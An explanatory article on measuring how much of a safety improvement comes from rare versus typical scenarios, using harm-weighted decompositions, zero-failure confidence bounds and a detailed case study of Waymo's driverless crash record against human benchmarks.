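# Measuring how much of a safety improvement comes from rare scenarios and how much from typical ones

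## What counts as rare, and how an improvement is divided

Safety evaluation estimates how often a system fails and how much harm the failures do. Developers and regulators usually summarize the result with an aggregate metric, a single number that averages or sums over all the situations the system encountered. For a self-driving car, it may be crashes per million miles. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, it may be the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that succeed in extracting a forbidden answer.

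A fall in such a number can have different causes. The car may brake slightly earlier in everyday traffic, it may have stopped hitting people who step out from behind parked vans at night, or it may drive exactly as before but on quieter streets because the operator has moved the fleet. Statisticians call the rare end of a distribution its tail, and the problem is to work out how much of an improvement came from the tail and how much from ordinary situations. This is difficult partly because people use "rare" to mean three different things.

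### Rare scenarios, rare outputs and rare outcomes

A rare scenario is a situation the system seldom encounters, such as a mattress lying on a motorway or a question in a language few users speak. A situation's frequency is its exposure, which evaluators count in miles, trips, queries or conversations. A rare output is an unusual response to an ordinary situation. Chatbots generate words partly at random, so the same ordinary request can produce a normal reply a hundred thousand times and a dangerous one once. A rare severe outcome is a failure with unusually bad consequences, such as a collision that kills someone when most collisions only damage the vehicles.

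These need not coincide, and in road statistics they can differ widely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sorts police-reported crashes by type. The figures below come from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, and the last column is the number of fatal crashes of each type divided by the total number of crashes of that type.

| Crash type | Share of all crashes | Share of fatal crashes | Fatal crashes per 1,000 of the type |
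|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 28.5% | 7.2% | 1.5 |
| Angle (as at a crossroads) | 22.7% | 18.7% | 5.1 |
| Head-on | 2.8% | 11.2% | 24 |
| Pedestrian | 1.1% | 18.0% | 98 |

Head-on and pedestrian crashes are both unusual and deadly. Angle crashes, however, are the second most common type in the country and the largest source of fatal crashes, so an evaluator who looked for deaths only among unusual crash types would miss nearly a fifth of the fatal crashes. A rare crash can also come from a common scenario, since cars pass pedestrians constantly but rarely hit them. A crash count reflects both how often a situation arises and how often it leads to a crash, so an evaluator has to separate the two before calling the scenario rare.

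Rare scenarios are easy to confuse with rare outputs. Suppose an evaluator scores a thousand chatbot replies, one per question, and pulls out the ten worst. These may come from dangerous questions, or from ordinary questions that happened to draw a bad reply. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates the two by the quantity the evaluator ranks. Ranking cases by their expected loss, the average over many repeated draws, picks out the risky cases. Ranking single draws also picks out cases of moderate risk that happened to draw a bad output. With only one reply per question, the evaluator can't tell these apart. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can train the model on a dangerous topic, but a stray bad reply may turn up under any topic.

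### Adding up the harm

To compare improvements across situations, an evaluator first sorts the situations into scenario classes, or strata, whose members are similar enough that their failures can be counted together. For example, the US report *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) defines 36 situations that precede a crash and sorts them into nine groups, including rear-end, lane change, pedestrian and crossing paths. The nine groups cover 94% of fatal light-vehicle crashes and 89% of all police-reported light-vehicle crashes.

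Each class i then has three numbers: the exposure eᵢ, the probability pᵢ that the system fails in one encounter, and the severity sᵢ, meaning the average harm once a failure has happened. Total harm is

R = Σ eᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

where Σ means "add up over all classes". The formula follows the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a close relative by de Gelder and colleagues, who multiply expected exposure, severity and controllability (the chance for the people involved to avert the harm by reacting in time).

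The usual training objectives in machine learning give every example the same weight, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. These objectives still reflect exposure, because common situations supply more examples. Unlike the harm formula, they leave out severity unless somebody adds weights or oversamples the dangerous cases. A plain failure rate also leaves out severity, because it is the harm formula with every sᵢ set to 1.

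Now let an upgrade change the system while the mix of situations stays put. Write hᵢ = pᵢ × sᵢ for the expected harm per encounter, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The exposures are common factors, so the reduction in harm splits cleanly:

R₀ − R₁ = Σ eᵢ × (hᵢ₀ − hᵢ₁)

Each term of the sum is one class's contribution. The tail share is the total contribution of the classes the evaluator defined as the tail, divided by the whole reduction.

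A failure count can miss large differences in harm. For example, a system might have 1,000 failures over some period, 900 in typical situations and 100 in rare ones, with each rare failure doing 50 times the harm of a typical one. In units of one typical failure, total harm is 900 + 100 × 50 = 5,900. Upgrade A removes 100 typical failures, upgrade B removes all 100 rare ones, and upgrade C removes a tenth of each kind.

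| Upgrade | Typical failures removed | Rare failures removed | Cut in failures | Cut in harm | Tail share of the cut in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 10% | 1.7% | 0% |
| B | 0 | 100 | 10% | 85% | 100% |
| C | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 85% |

All three would appear in a press release as a 10% improvement, but B prevents fifty times as much harm as A. In C, rare situations account for a tenth of the improvement by count and 85% by harm, even though the system improved by the same proportion everywhere. A high tail share therefore doesn't prove that the developers did anything special about rare cases. It may only reflect where the harm already was, so reports should also give the percentage improvement within each class.

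The tail share is also unreliable when some classes improve and others get worse. Reynolds constructs a hundred test items, of which fifty improve by 0.20 and fifty deteriorate by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean change is zero, so a share of it is meaningless. In real data, gains and losses can partly cancel. For an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, Reynolds reports a median net change of under one percentage point across 32 comparisons, while the average item moved by nearly seven points in one direction or the other. In another of Reynolds's constructed cases, no item changes, but ten of the hundred have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after. The tail share only describes change, so the remaining risk needs a separate measure.

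### When the mix of situations changes

Holding exposure fixed is convenient, and often false. Fleets move to new cities, and chatbots acquire new users. Demographers met this problem long ago with death rates: one town may have more deaths per head than another because people of the same age die sooner there, or simply because more of its residents are old. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to separate the two. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formula, which carries over to harm if eᵢ now stands for the share of all trips that fall in class i:

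R₀ − R₁ = Σ ½(eᵢ₀ + eᵢ₁) × (hᵢ₀ − hᵢ₁) + Σ ½(hᵢ₀ + hᵢ₁) × (eᵢ₀ − eᵢ₁)

The first sum, the performance part, weights the change in harm within each class by the average of the old and new exposure. The second, the mix part, weights the change in exposure by the average harm. The cross terms cancel when the products are expanded, so the two parts add up exactly to the total change. Kitagawa worked with rates, but *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* notes that the method works whenever a quantity is the product of two others, one of them generally a composition, so it can be used for harm per trip. The method needs only class totals, which an operator could supply without releasing individual trip records.

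Suppose a fleet makes 98% of its trips in ordinary conditions and 2% in hard ones. Harm per thousand trips is 1 unit in ordinary conditions and 100 in hard ones, so the fleet averages 0.98 + 2.00 = 2.98. A year later, only 1% of trips are hard and harm on those trips has fallen to 80, while ordinary trips are as safe as before. The average is now 0.99 + 0.80 = 1.79, a fall of 40%. Using the average share of hard trips over the two years, better performance on them accounts for 1.5% × 20 = 0.30 of the 1.19-unit reduction. The other 0.89, about three quarters of the apparent improvement, comes from the fleet making a smaller share of its trips in hard conditions.

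The split depends on the convention of averaging the old and new weights. Weighting by the old mix attributes 0.40 units, or 34% of the fall, to performance, while weighting by the new mix attributes 0.20 units, or 17%. Kitagawa also offered a version with three components, which keeps the interaction between the two changes as a separate term. Where failure probability and severity change separately (a car may crash just as often but at lower speed), there are three factors to separate. *Bladder cancer in Africa, 2010–2023* applies the usual procedure to population size, age structure and disease rates, replacing the old values with the new ones in each of the six possible orders and averaging the results.

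The parts of a change can have opposite signs. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* reports that the incidence of dengue rose by 24.58 cases per 100,000 people. Higher risk within age groups added 43.91, and a changing age mix subtracted 19.33 because a smaller part of the population was in the young age groups where dengue is most common. These are 179% and minus 79% of the total change. Such shares are valid, but anyone who expects shares to lie between 0 and 100% will misread them. Similarly, if users give an AI system increasingly hard tasks, its overall failure rate could rise even if it improves in every class.

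The arithmetic can't show what caused a change. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* includes this warning about its own Kitagawa results, and it is particularly relevant to automated driving. Putze and colleagues object to de Gelder's model because exposure to a scenario class can't be independent of the driving system. A car that keeps a long following distance will meet fewer emergencies, and a Kitagawa table will attribute the benefit of that good driving to an "easier mix" of scenarios. It will do the same if an operator cancels service in heavy rain. Whether to credit the system depends on why exposure changed, which has to be determined separately.

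Machine-learning researchers have related tools for models applied to new data. *TRACE* (2026) considers a hospital that retrains a model for new patients and must not harm its old ones. It bounds the change in the model's error by four terms, which cover the change of model, the shift in inputs, and the gaps between sample and population on the old and new data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for a subgroup whose results have deteriorated unacceptably, then tests which shifts could explain the decline. The second paper is more relevant to tails, since a small group's results can worsen considerably before the average changes much.

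### What a handful of failures can establish

This arithmetic treats the failure probabilities as known. In practice, evaluators estimate them from counts, and for rare scenarios the counts are small, often zero.

A confidence interval is the usual way to express how much a count leaves open. The 95% upper bound on a failure rate is the highest rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still turn up 5% of the time. With no failures at all the bound takes only a few lines to derive. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that equal to 5%:

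(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit it to the statistician Hanley and recommend it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for keyhole operations. They applied it to published series of gallbladder and appendix removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The approximation is good enough even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

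The same logic applies when there are a few failures, but the bound is a little higher. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a law firm tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests and will accept a defect rate of up to 3%. If one memo is defective, the upper bound is 2.35% and the assistant passes. If two are defective, the bound is 3.11%, so the test doesn't settle whether the defect rate is acceptable. Even with no defective memos, the bound would be about 1.5%.

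Suppose upgrade B is tested with only a hundredth of the original exposure, in which the old system would have produced about 9 typical failures and 1 rare one. The upgraded system produces 9 typical failures and no rare ones. A system with an unchanged rare-failure rate would also produce no rare failures 37% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of an improvement in the tail. The upper bound is 3 rare failures, three times the number expected from the old system. Each does 50 times the harm of a typical failure, so the upper bound on harm from the tail is 150 units, compared with 9 from everything else. The tail share therefore depends most on the class of failures with the least evidence. This shortage of evidence is the reason for methods that look beyond the observed failures, such as extreme value theory, which extrapolates from large values to larger ones.

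People also misuse the rule by treating its bound as an estimate. A large bound may only mean that the test was short. Combining bounds is worse. Suppose Swanson's 36 scenarios are equally common and a vehicle passes 1,000 trials in each without a failure. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.3% for every scenario, so their average is also 0.3%. Applied to all 36,000 trials together, the rule gives 0.008%. The larger figure would be right only if all 36 worst cases held at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that compounding pessimism in this way leads to incoherent comparisons between options.

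Winkler, Smith and Fryback make a similar complaint in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the count with what people already knew about the risk, and write that it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems right for a sum of expected harms, provided the report discloses the prior knowledge, because after zero failures the estimate depends heavily on it.

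The independence assumption may also be wrong. A thousand rewordings of one prompt are not a thousand independent trials, and neither are a thousand passes through the same junction on the same afternoon.

### Where the tail begins and what a failure weighs

Even with unlimited data, two choices would remain before anyone could state a tail share.

One choice is where to draw the boundary between rare and typical scenarios. In NHTSA's table, eleven crash types each make up less than 2% of all crashes, and together they account for 43% of the fatal ones. Raising the cut-off to 3% adds head-on crashes and brings the figure to 54%. How finely the evaluator divides crashes into classes matters as much as the cut-off. Rear-end crashes are the most common type in the country, but rear-end crashes in fog, at night, involving a trailer are rare, and with enough subdivision every failure belongs to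 a rare class. Swanson's nine groups and 36 scenarios describe the same crashes but would put different ones in the tail. Defining the tail by outcomes avoids the need for classes but still requires a cut-off. Conditional value at risk, for instance, averages severity within the worst 5% of cases, or the worst 1%.

The other choice is the severity weight. The US Department of Transportation's scale for cost-benefit studies (USDOT, 2024) values a crash with only property damage at $9,500, an injury crash at $329,500 and a fatal crash at $14,806,000. On that scale, a fatal crash weighs as much as about 45 injury crashes, close to the factor of 50 in the example above, or roughly 1,560 property-damage crashes. When these values are multiplied by NHTSA's crash counts, fatal crashes account for 48% of the harm, though they are only 0.6% of all crashes. Rear-end crashes still do more harm than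 pedestrian crashes, 18% of the total against 10%, because they cause so many injuries. If typical failures in the example of upgrades A, B and C were property-damage crashes, upgrade B would cut harm by 79% with injury crashes as the rare failures and by 99% with fatal crashes.

Data can inform these weights but don't determine them. The US Department of Transportation raised its value of a statistical life, the amount it uses for preventing one death, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 to account for changes in prices and incomes. The share of an improvement attributed to rare scenarios could shift over those years even if nothing changed on the road. Chatbot evaluators have no comparable official table, and one would be hard to create because it would have to weigh the harm of a leaked address against that of instructions for a poison.

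*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a separate limit for each level of severity, so that no scenario may cause events at least that severe more often than a stated rate per hour of use. This avoids converting different harms, such as deaths and dented cars, into a common unit. The method takes the limits as given, so someone still has to choose them.

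## Waymo's crash record over 271 million miles

Waymo runs a taxi service in several American cities, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Waymo (2026) announced these figures on 24 September, and they were still its latest in late November.

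The improvement comes from replacing human drivers, so "before" means the average human crash record and "after" means Waymo's. Waymo's record combines every version of its software, so it can't show whether the newest version handles rare situations better than older ones did.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The data on Waymo's own crashes come from federal reports. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Waymo counts a crash, regardless of fault, if its car was in traffic and was physically involved in the collision. It records whether anyone reported an injury, whether an airbag went off in any vehicle, and whether anyone was seriously injured or killed. For that last category, it requests the police report and counts the crash if the officer recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. If Waymo can't get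 the report before publication, it marks the case as unknown. It doesn't yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

The human crash rates come from state police records and estimates of traffic volume in the same counties. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team of Waymo researchers, describe the method in a journal article covering the first 56.7 million miles. They count crashed vehicles because counting crashes would make Waymo look worse than human drivers with the same record. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and then collides with another car has the same record as each of those drivers, but its crash rate would look twice as high when compared with one crash per 200 miles. For the whole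 United States in 2022, the two methods give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Waymo excludes freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data because its own cars have driven few miles on freeways. The comparison therefore applies only to surface streets.

Taxi passengers mostly travel in dense districts, where crashes are more frequent. To allow for this, Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile. If λ_c is the human crash rate in cell c, and w_c is the share of Waymo's miles that fall in that cell, the benchmark is

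b = Σ w_c × λ_c

Like Kitagawa's method, this adjustment separates differences in performance from differences in mix, but it only accounts for the mix of driving locations. In data to July 2024, it raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag deployments and 29% for injuries, according to Waymo's release notes (2025).

Crash rates also vary by time of day, which the published benchmark doesn't adjust for, but Waymo's main results don't depend on that omission. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used commercial traffic data to make the adjustment for Waymo's first 127 million miles. They found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the overall average, and that Waymo does a larger share of its driving at dangerous hours than human drivers do. After adjusting for both place and time, they estimated reductions of 82% for any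 injury, 86% for airbag deployment and 90% for serious injury (interval 78% to 100%).

The last adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so the correction multiplies the injury benchmark by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, for which no underreporting estimate exists, or for serious injuries.

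### Reductions by severity

Waymo publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, and the other counts in this table follow from those. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's own crash count but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Avoided | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 841 | 82% | 79–85% |
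| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 357 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 55 | 95% | 85–99% |

The serious-injury result depends on about three crashes. With three observed, the long-run average over 271 million miles could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the estimated reduction ranges from 85% to 99%. Reclassifying one "unknown" case as a serious-injury crash would raise the count by a third.

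Even so, serious crashes seem to have fallen by more than injury crashes in general. If Waymo had cut both by 82%, we would expect about ten serious crashes, and the probability of three or fewer would be below 1%. This is evidence of an extra reduction in serious crashes, but not necessarily of better driving, because an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure.

The trend over time is much weaker evidence. Waymo (2026) put the reduction in serious crashes at 92% in March 2026, after 170 million miles, and at 94% in June, after 220 million. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 36 serious crashes over 170 million miles, 47 over 220 million and 58 over 271 million. A constant total of three serious Waymo crashes would produce the percentages reported at all three mileages, so the rise may mean only that no new serious crash happened in the last 100 million miles.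 If Waymo's underlying rate had stayed at three per 170 million miles, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of going that far without one.

The evidence from single cities is weaker still. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. Waymo had none, but by the rule of three its expected number could be as high as three, so the reduction is probably at least 70%. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than them would have none 15% of the time.

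### Where the avoided crashes were

Waymo sorts its crashes into eleven types and gives injury counts for nine of them. Subtracting those nine counts from the total gives the counts for the other two, head-on and backing crashes.

| Crash type | Expected injury crashes | Waymo | Reduction | Share of all avoided | Share of those remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 46% | 8% |
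| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 10% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 10% | 4% |
| Single-vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 8% | 1% |
| Lateral (sideways contact) | 68 | 12 | 82% | 7% | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 7% | 5% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% | 4% | 13% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 4% | 4% |
| Head-on and backing | 35 | 16 | 54% | 2% | 9% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% | 2% | 2% |

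Nearly half of the gain came from a drop in intersection crashes, the most common type of injury crash for human drivers in these cities. Waymo did much less well on front-to-rear crashes, the second most common type. They make up a sixth of the crashes expected from human drivers but almost half of the crashes Waymo still has.

These counts also give a tail share by crash type. If a type is rare when it makes up less than a tenth of expected injury crashes, then all types except intersection and front-to-rear crashes are in the tail. The rare types account for 44% of expected crashes and 44% of avoided ones. Crashes fell by 82% in both the rare group and the common group, so by this definition Waymo's advantage is the same in the tail as elsewhere. The reductions vary widely within the common group, where one type fell by 96% and the other by 48%.

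With a 5% cut-off, the tail shrinks to motorcycle, head-on, backing and miscellaneous crashes. These fell by 72% but account for only 8% of the gain. Under either definition, "rare" describes the type of crash, not the driving situation. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars cross an intersection or pass a cyclist, so how often they encounter each situation is unknown.

Head-on crashes are among the deadliest types, but the data don't establish whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers. At the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have had 13 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, and they had 9. If they were as likely to have such crashes as human drivers, they would have had 9 or fewer about 17% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of two thirds to an increase of about 30%. The overall reduction across crash types is large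 and well established. In the same airbag data, Waymo had 12 intersection crashes where 241 were expected, and no single-vehicle crashes where 54 were expected.

Severity gives another way to define the tail. Serious crashes make up 55 of the 841 avoided injury crashes, or 6.5%. If each serious crash counts as w lesser ones, the severity tail share is

55w / (55w + 786)

If one serious crash counts as much as 20 less serious ones (w = 20), serious crashes account for 58% of the reduction in weighted harm. Their share is 26% at w = 5 and 87% at w = 100, and it passes one half at about w = 14. At w = 20, serious crashes would already make up 55% of the expected harm, so most of the 58% reflects their initial share. The weighted total falls by 89% at w = 20, compared with 82% for the unweighted count.

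Chance variation in the count of three serious crashes barely affects this tail share, which stays between 56% and 59% across the interval. But it greatly affects serious crashes' share of the remaining harm, which could be anywhere from 6% to 49% at a weight of 20.

Of the two counts in the tail share, only the count of all injury crashes is corrected for underreporting. The correction adds about 327 of the 1,024 expected injury crashes, while the 58 expected serious crashes come directly from police records. Without the correction, the estimate of injury crashes avoided would be 514, a reduction of 74%. The serious share would rise from 6.5% to 10.7%, or from 58% to 71% if serious crashes are given a weight of 20. Dropping the correction isn't clearly fairer, because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police. Anyone who reports only one of these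 shares should state which benchmark they used.

### The IIHS study and the reporting threshold

The most useful check on Waymo's figures is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. Like Waymo, it excluded freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes took place. Waymo also reweights the human data by location and adds an estimate of unreported crashes, but the study did neither.

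The comparison excludes automated vehicles' minor crashes to make their record comparable with that of human drivers. Until June 2025, the federal reporting rule for automated vehicles covered contact with any amount of damage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report it even then.

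Teoh and his co-authors read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the vehicles' expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each case. They classified only 22% of the crashes as police-reportable or possibly so.

The choice of threshold can reverse the result. The first three rows below compare different selections of Waymo's driverless crashes with the same human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The last row uses the human injury rate of 1.49 per million miles.

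| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the study sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Known to involve an injury | 14 | 0.28 | 81% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the 68% as their headline figure, which includes the doubtful cases so as not to flatter Waymo. They also argue that their coding is conservative because the federal files record police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. But the files also record it in 16% of the many crashes they judged not reportable. Across all the groups, about 179 crashes had some police involvement, more than the 159 they kept. Some of those officers may have come only because the car had no driver, so this doesn't prove that the threshold was too strict,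 but it weakens the claim that the method is biased against Waymo.

The 81% reduction in injury crashes excludes seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity, half as many as Waymo's known injury crashes. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both Waymo and the benchmark lowers the estimated reduction to 75%.

Comparing the results by city with Waymo's shows how much the estimates depend on the data on human drivers. The injury reductions in the IIHS columns are calculated from the study's published counts.

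| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 76% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 78% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 3% higher | too few miles | 84% lower |

Austin's IIHS figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to draw a conclusion from. San Francisco is harder to explain because it has the worst result in the first column and the best in the last.

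Reporting thresholds are part of the explanation. Arizona requires a police report for crashes with at least $300 of damage, and California for those with at least $1,000. Waymo notes that Californian police records systematically miss crashes with only property damage, and for that reason it removed its own comparison of police-reported crashes from its main page in June 2025. The IIHS data fit this explanation, since injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix. Missing minor crashes lower the recorded human crash rate, which makes Waymo's advantage look small. For injury crashes alone, the reductions are similar in the three larger cities, though they are based on only 14 Waymo crashes in total.

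The rest comes from where the human drivers drove. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while its human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Scaling the IIHS injury rates up for unreported crashes gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, nearly identical to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco it gives 1.87, less than a third of Waymo's benchmark. The IIHS area for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts its taxis serve.

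The San Francisco benchmark strongly affects the overall result because the city accounts for 59% of Waymo's avoided injury crashes but 30% of its miles. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco and keeping Waymo's benchmarks for the other cities lowers the overall reduction from 82% to 71%. The 71% figure is probably too low because it compares city-centre taxis with suburban traffic. Waymo's advantage is large under either benchmark, but its size is less certain than the interval from 79% to 85% suggests.

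A change to the federal reporting rule on 16 June 2025 makes old and new crash counts harder to combine. Operators no longer have to report a crash with no injury and less than $1,000 of damage unless it involved a single vehicle or the automated car struck something. No data on human drivers use this threshold, so Waymo has stopped comparing itself with human drivers on crashes with any property damage. Operators must still report injury and airbag crashes, so the results in the severity table are unaffected. The dropped comparison was not very informative about safety, because in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

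Results for rare crash types are uncertain in the IIHS data. Only three Waymo crashes involved cyclists, so the rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. The results for pedestrians, motorcyclists and head-on crashes are also compatible with no improvement. The results for front-to-rear crashes are clearer. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. This may explain why front-to-rear crashes dominate the remaining crashes in Waymo's own data, since better driving can prevent a car from hitting the one in front but has less influence over the driver behind.

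### What the mix of crashes can show without mileage

Every result so far requires a count of miles driven, which most operators don't publish. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for "automated driving system"), Jang (2026) avoids this problem by studying what share of automated vehicles' crashes are of each type. The analysis therefore includes every company that reports to NHTSA, including Cruise, a former Waymo competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

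A type's share of crashes carries some information about its rate. Let h be the human rate for one type of crash and H the human rate for all crashes, with m and M the corresponding rates for automated vehicles. The type's share is h/H among human crashes and m/M among automated ones. Dividing the second by the first gives

(m/M) / (h/H) = (m/h) / (M/H)

The right-hand side compares the change in this type's rate with the change in the total, and it is below 1 exactly when the type has fallen by a larger percentage than the total. In Waymo's injury data, intersection crashes fell to 3.7% of the human level and all injury crashes fell to 17.9%. The ratio is 0.21, so intersection crashes dropped from 39% to 8% of all injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes fell by a smaller percentage than the total, so their share nearly tripled.

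The shares don't measure the total. If automated vehicles had twice as many crashes of every type, the shares would not change. A type of crash could even become more frequent while its share fell, if other crashes increased faster.

Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the companies' crash descriptions by the scheme NHTSA uses for its national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024, of which 456 or 576 were driverless, depending on the definition. When a car has no driver, Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered "remote", so selecting only "none" gives 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

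To check whether the reporting threshold affected the results, Jang repeated the analysis with five definitions of a reportable crash. A sixth version reweighted the human data to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive. Each version was run with two definitions of driverless, and in all twelve combinations, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was 0.09 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.16 to 0.56 times the human share. Both differences fit the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo reports.

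The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. The model's crash types matched the structured fields in the federal files only 74% of the time overall, but it identified every single-vehicle crash. Its only errors in that category were labeling some other crashes as single-vehicle, and correcting them makes the difference larger.

The files contain no field for checking the model's classification of turns across another vehicle's path. Jang instead assumed that this type included every crash with another motor vehicle in which either driver was turning left or making a U-turn. With the ordinary human data, Waymo's share was still 0.57 to 0.82 times the human share. With the reweighted data, the ratio rose above 1, so in that version the result depends on trusting the model's classification.

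Jang also compared how often automated vehicles hit the car in front with how often they were hit from behind. Among human drivers in rear-end crashes, there is one striking vehicle for every struck one. For automated vehicles, the ratio of striking to struck was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio could also be low if automated vehicles often braked hard and were hit from behind more as a result. Jang checked for this indirectly, by looking at how often the struck car was stationary, and found no sign of it in rear-end crashes.

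### Tow trucks and empty cars

Towing is a poor indicator of crash severity for robotaxis, though researchers often use it as one. In the federal files, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. If damage explained the tows, the automated vehicle should be towed less often, since it is usually the stationary one that someone else hits. The likelier explanation is that operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, whatever its condition.

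Counting tows of Waymo's own vehicles can make it look as if Waymo has a problem with rare events when it doesn't. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes appeared to have 10.3 times their share among human crashes, and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way had 2.2 times theirs. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes qualified, and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34. Both apparent weaknesses came from fleet logistics.

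Empty cars create the opposite error. They make Waymo's crashes look milder because a robotaxi often has no one inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. In the harm formula, this lowers the severity of a crash but not its probability.

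Jang estimated the effect of empty cars from a data field about seat belts, which has an entry for vehicles with no passenger. Someone was injured in 65.6% of the crashes with human drivers and 28.1% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Jang attributes the difference between the two gaps, 42% of the original gap, to empty cars. The estimate comes from 167 driverless crashes and assumes that trips with and without passengers are otherwise alike, though they may differ in route, hour and speed.

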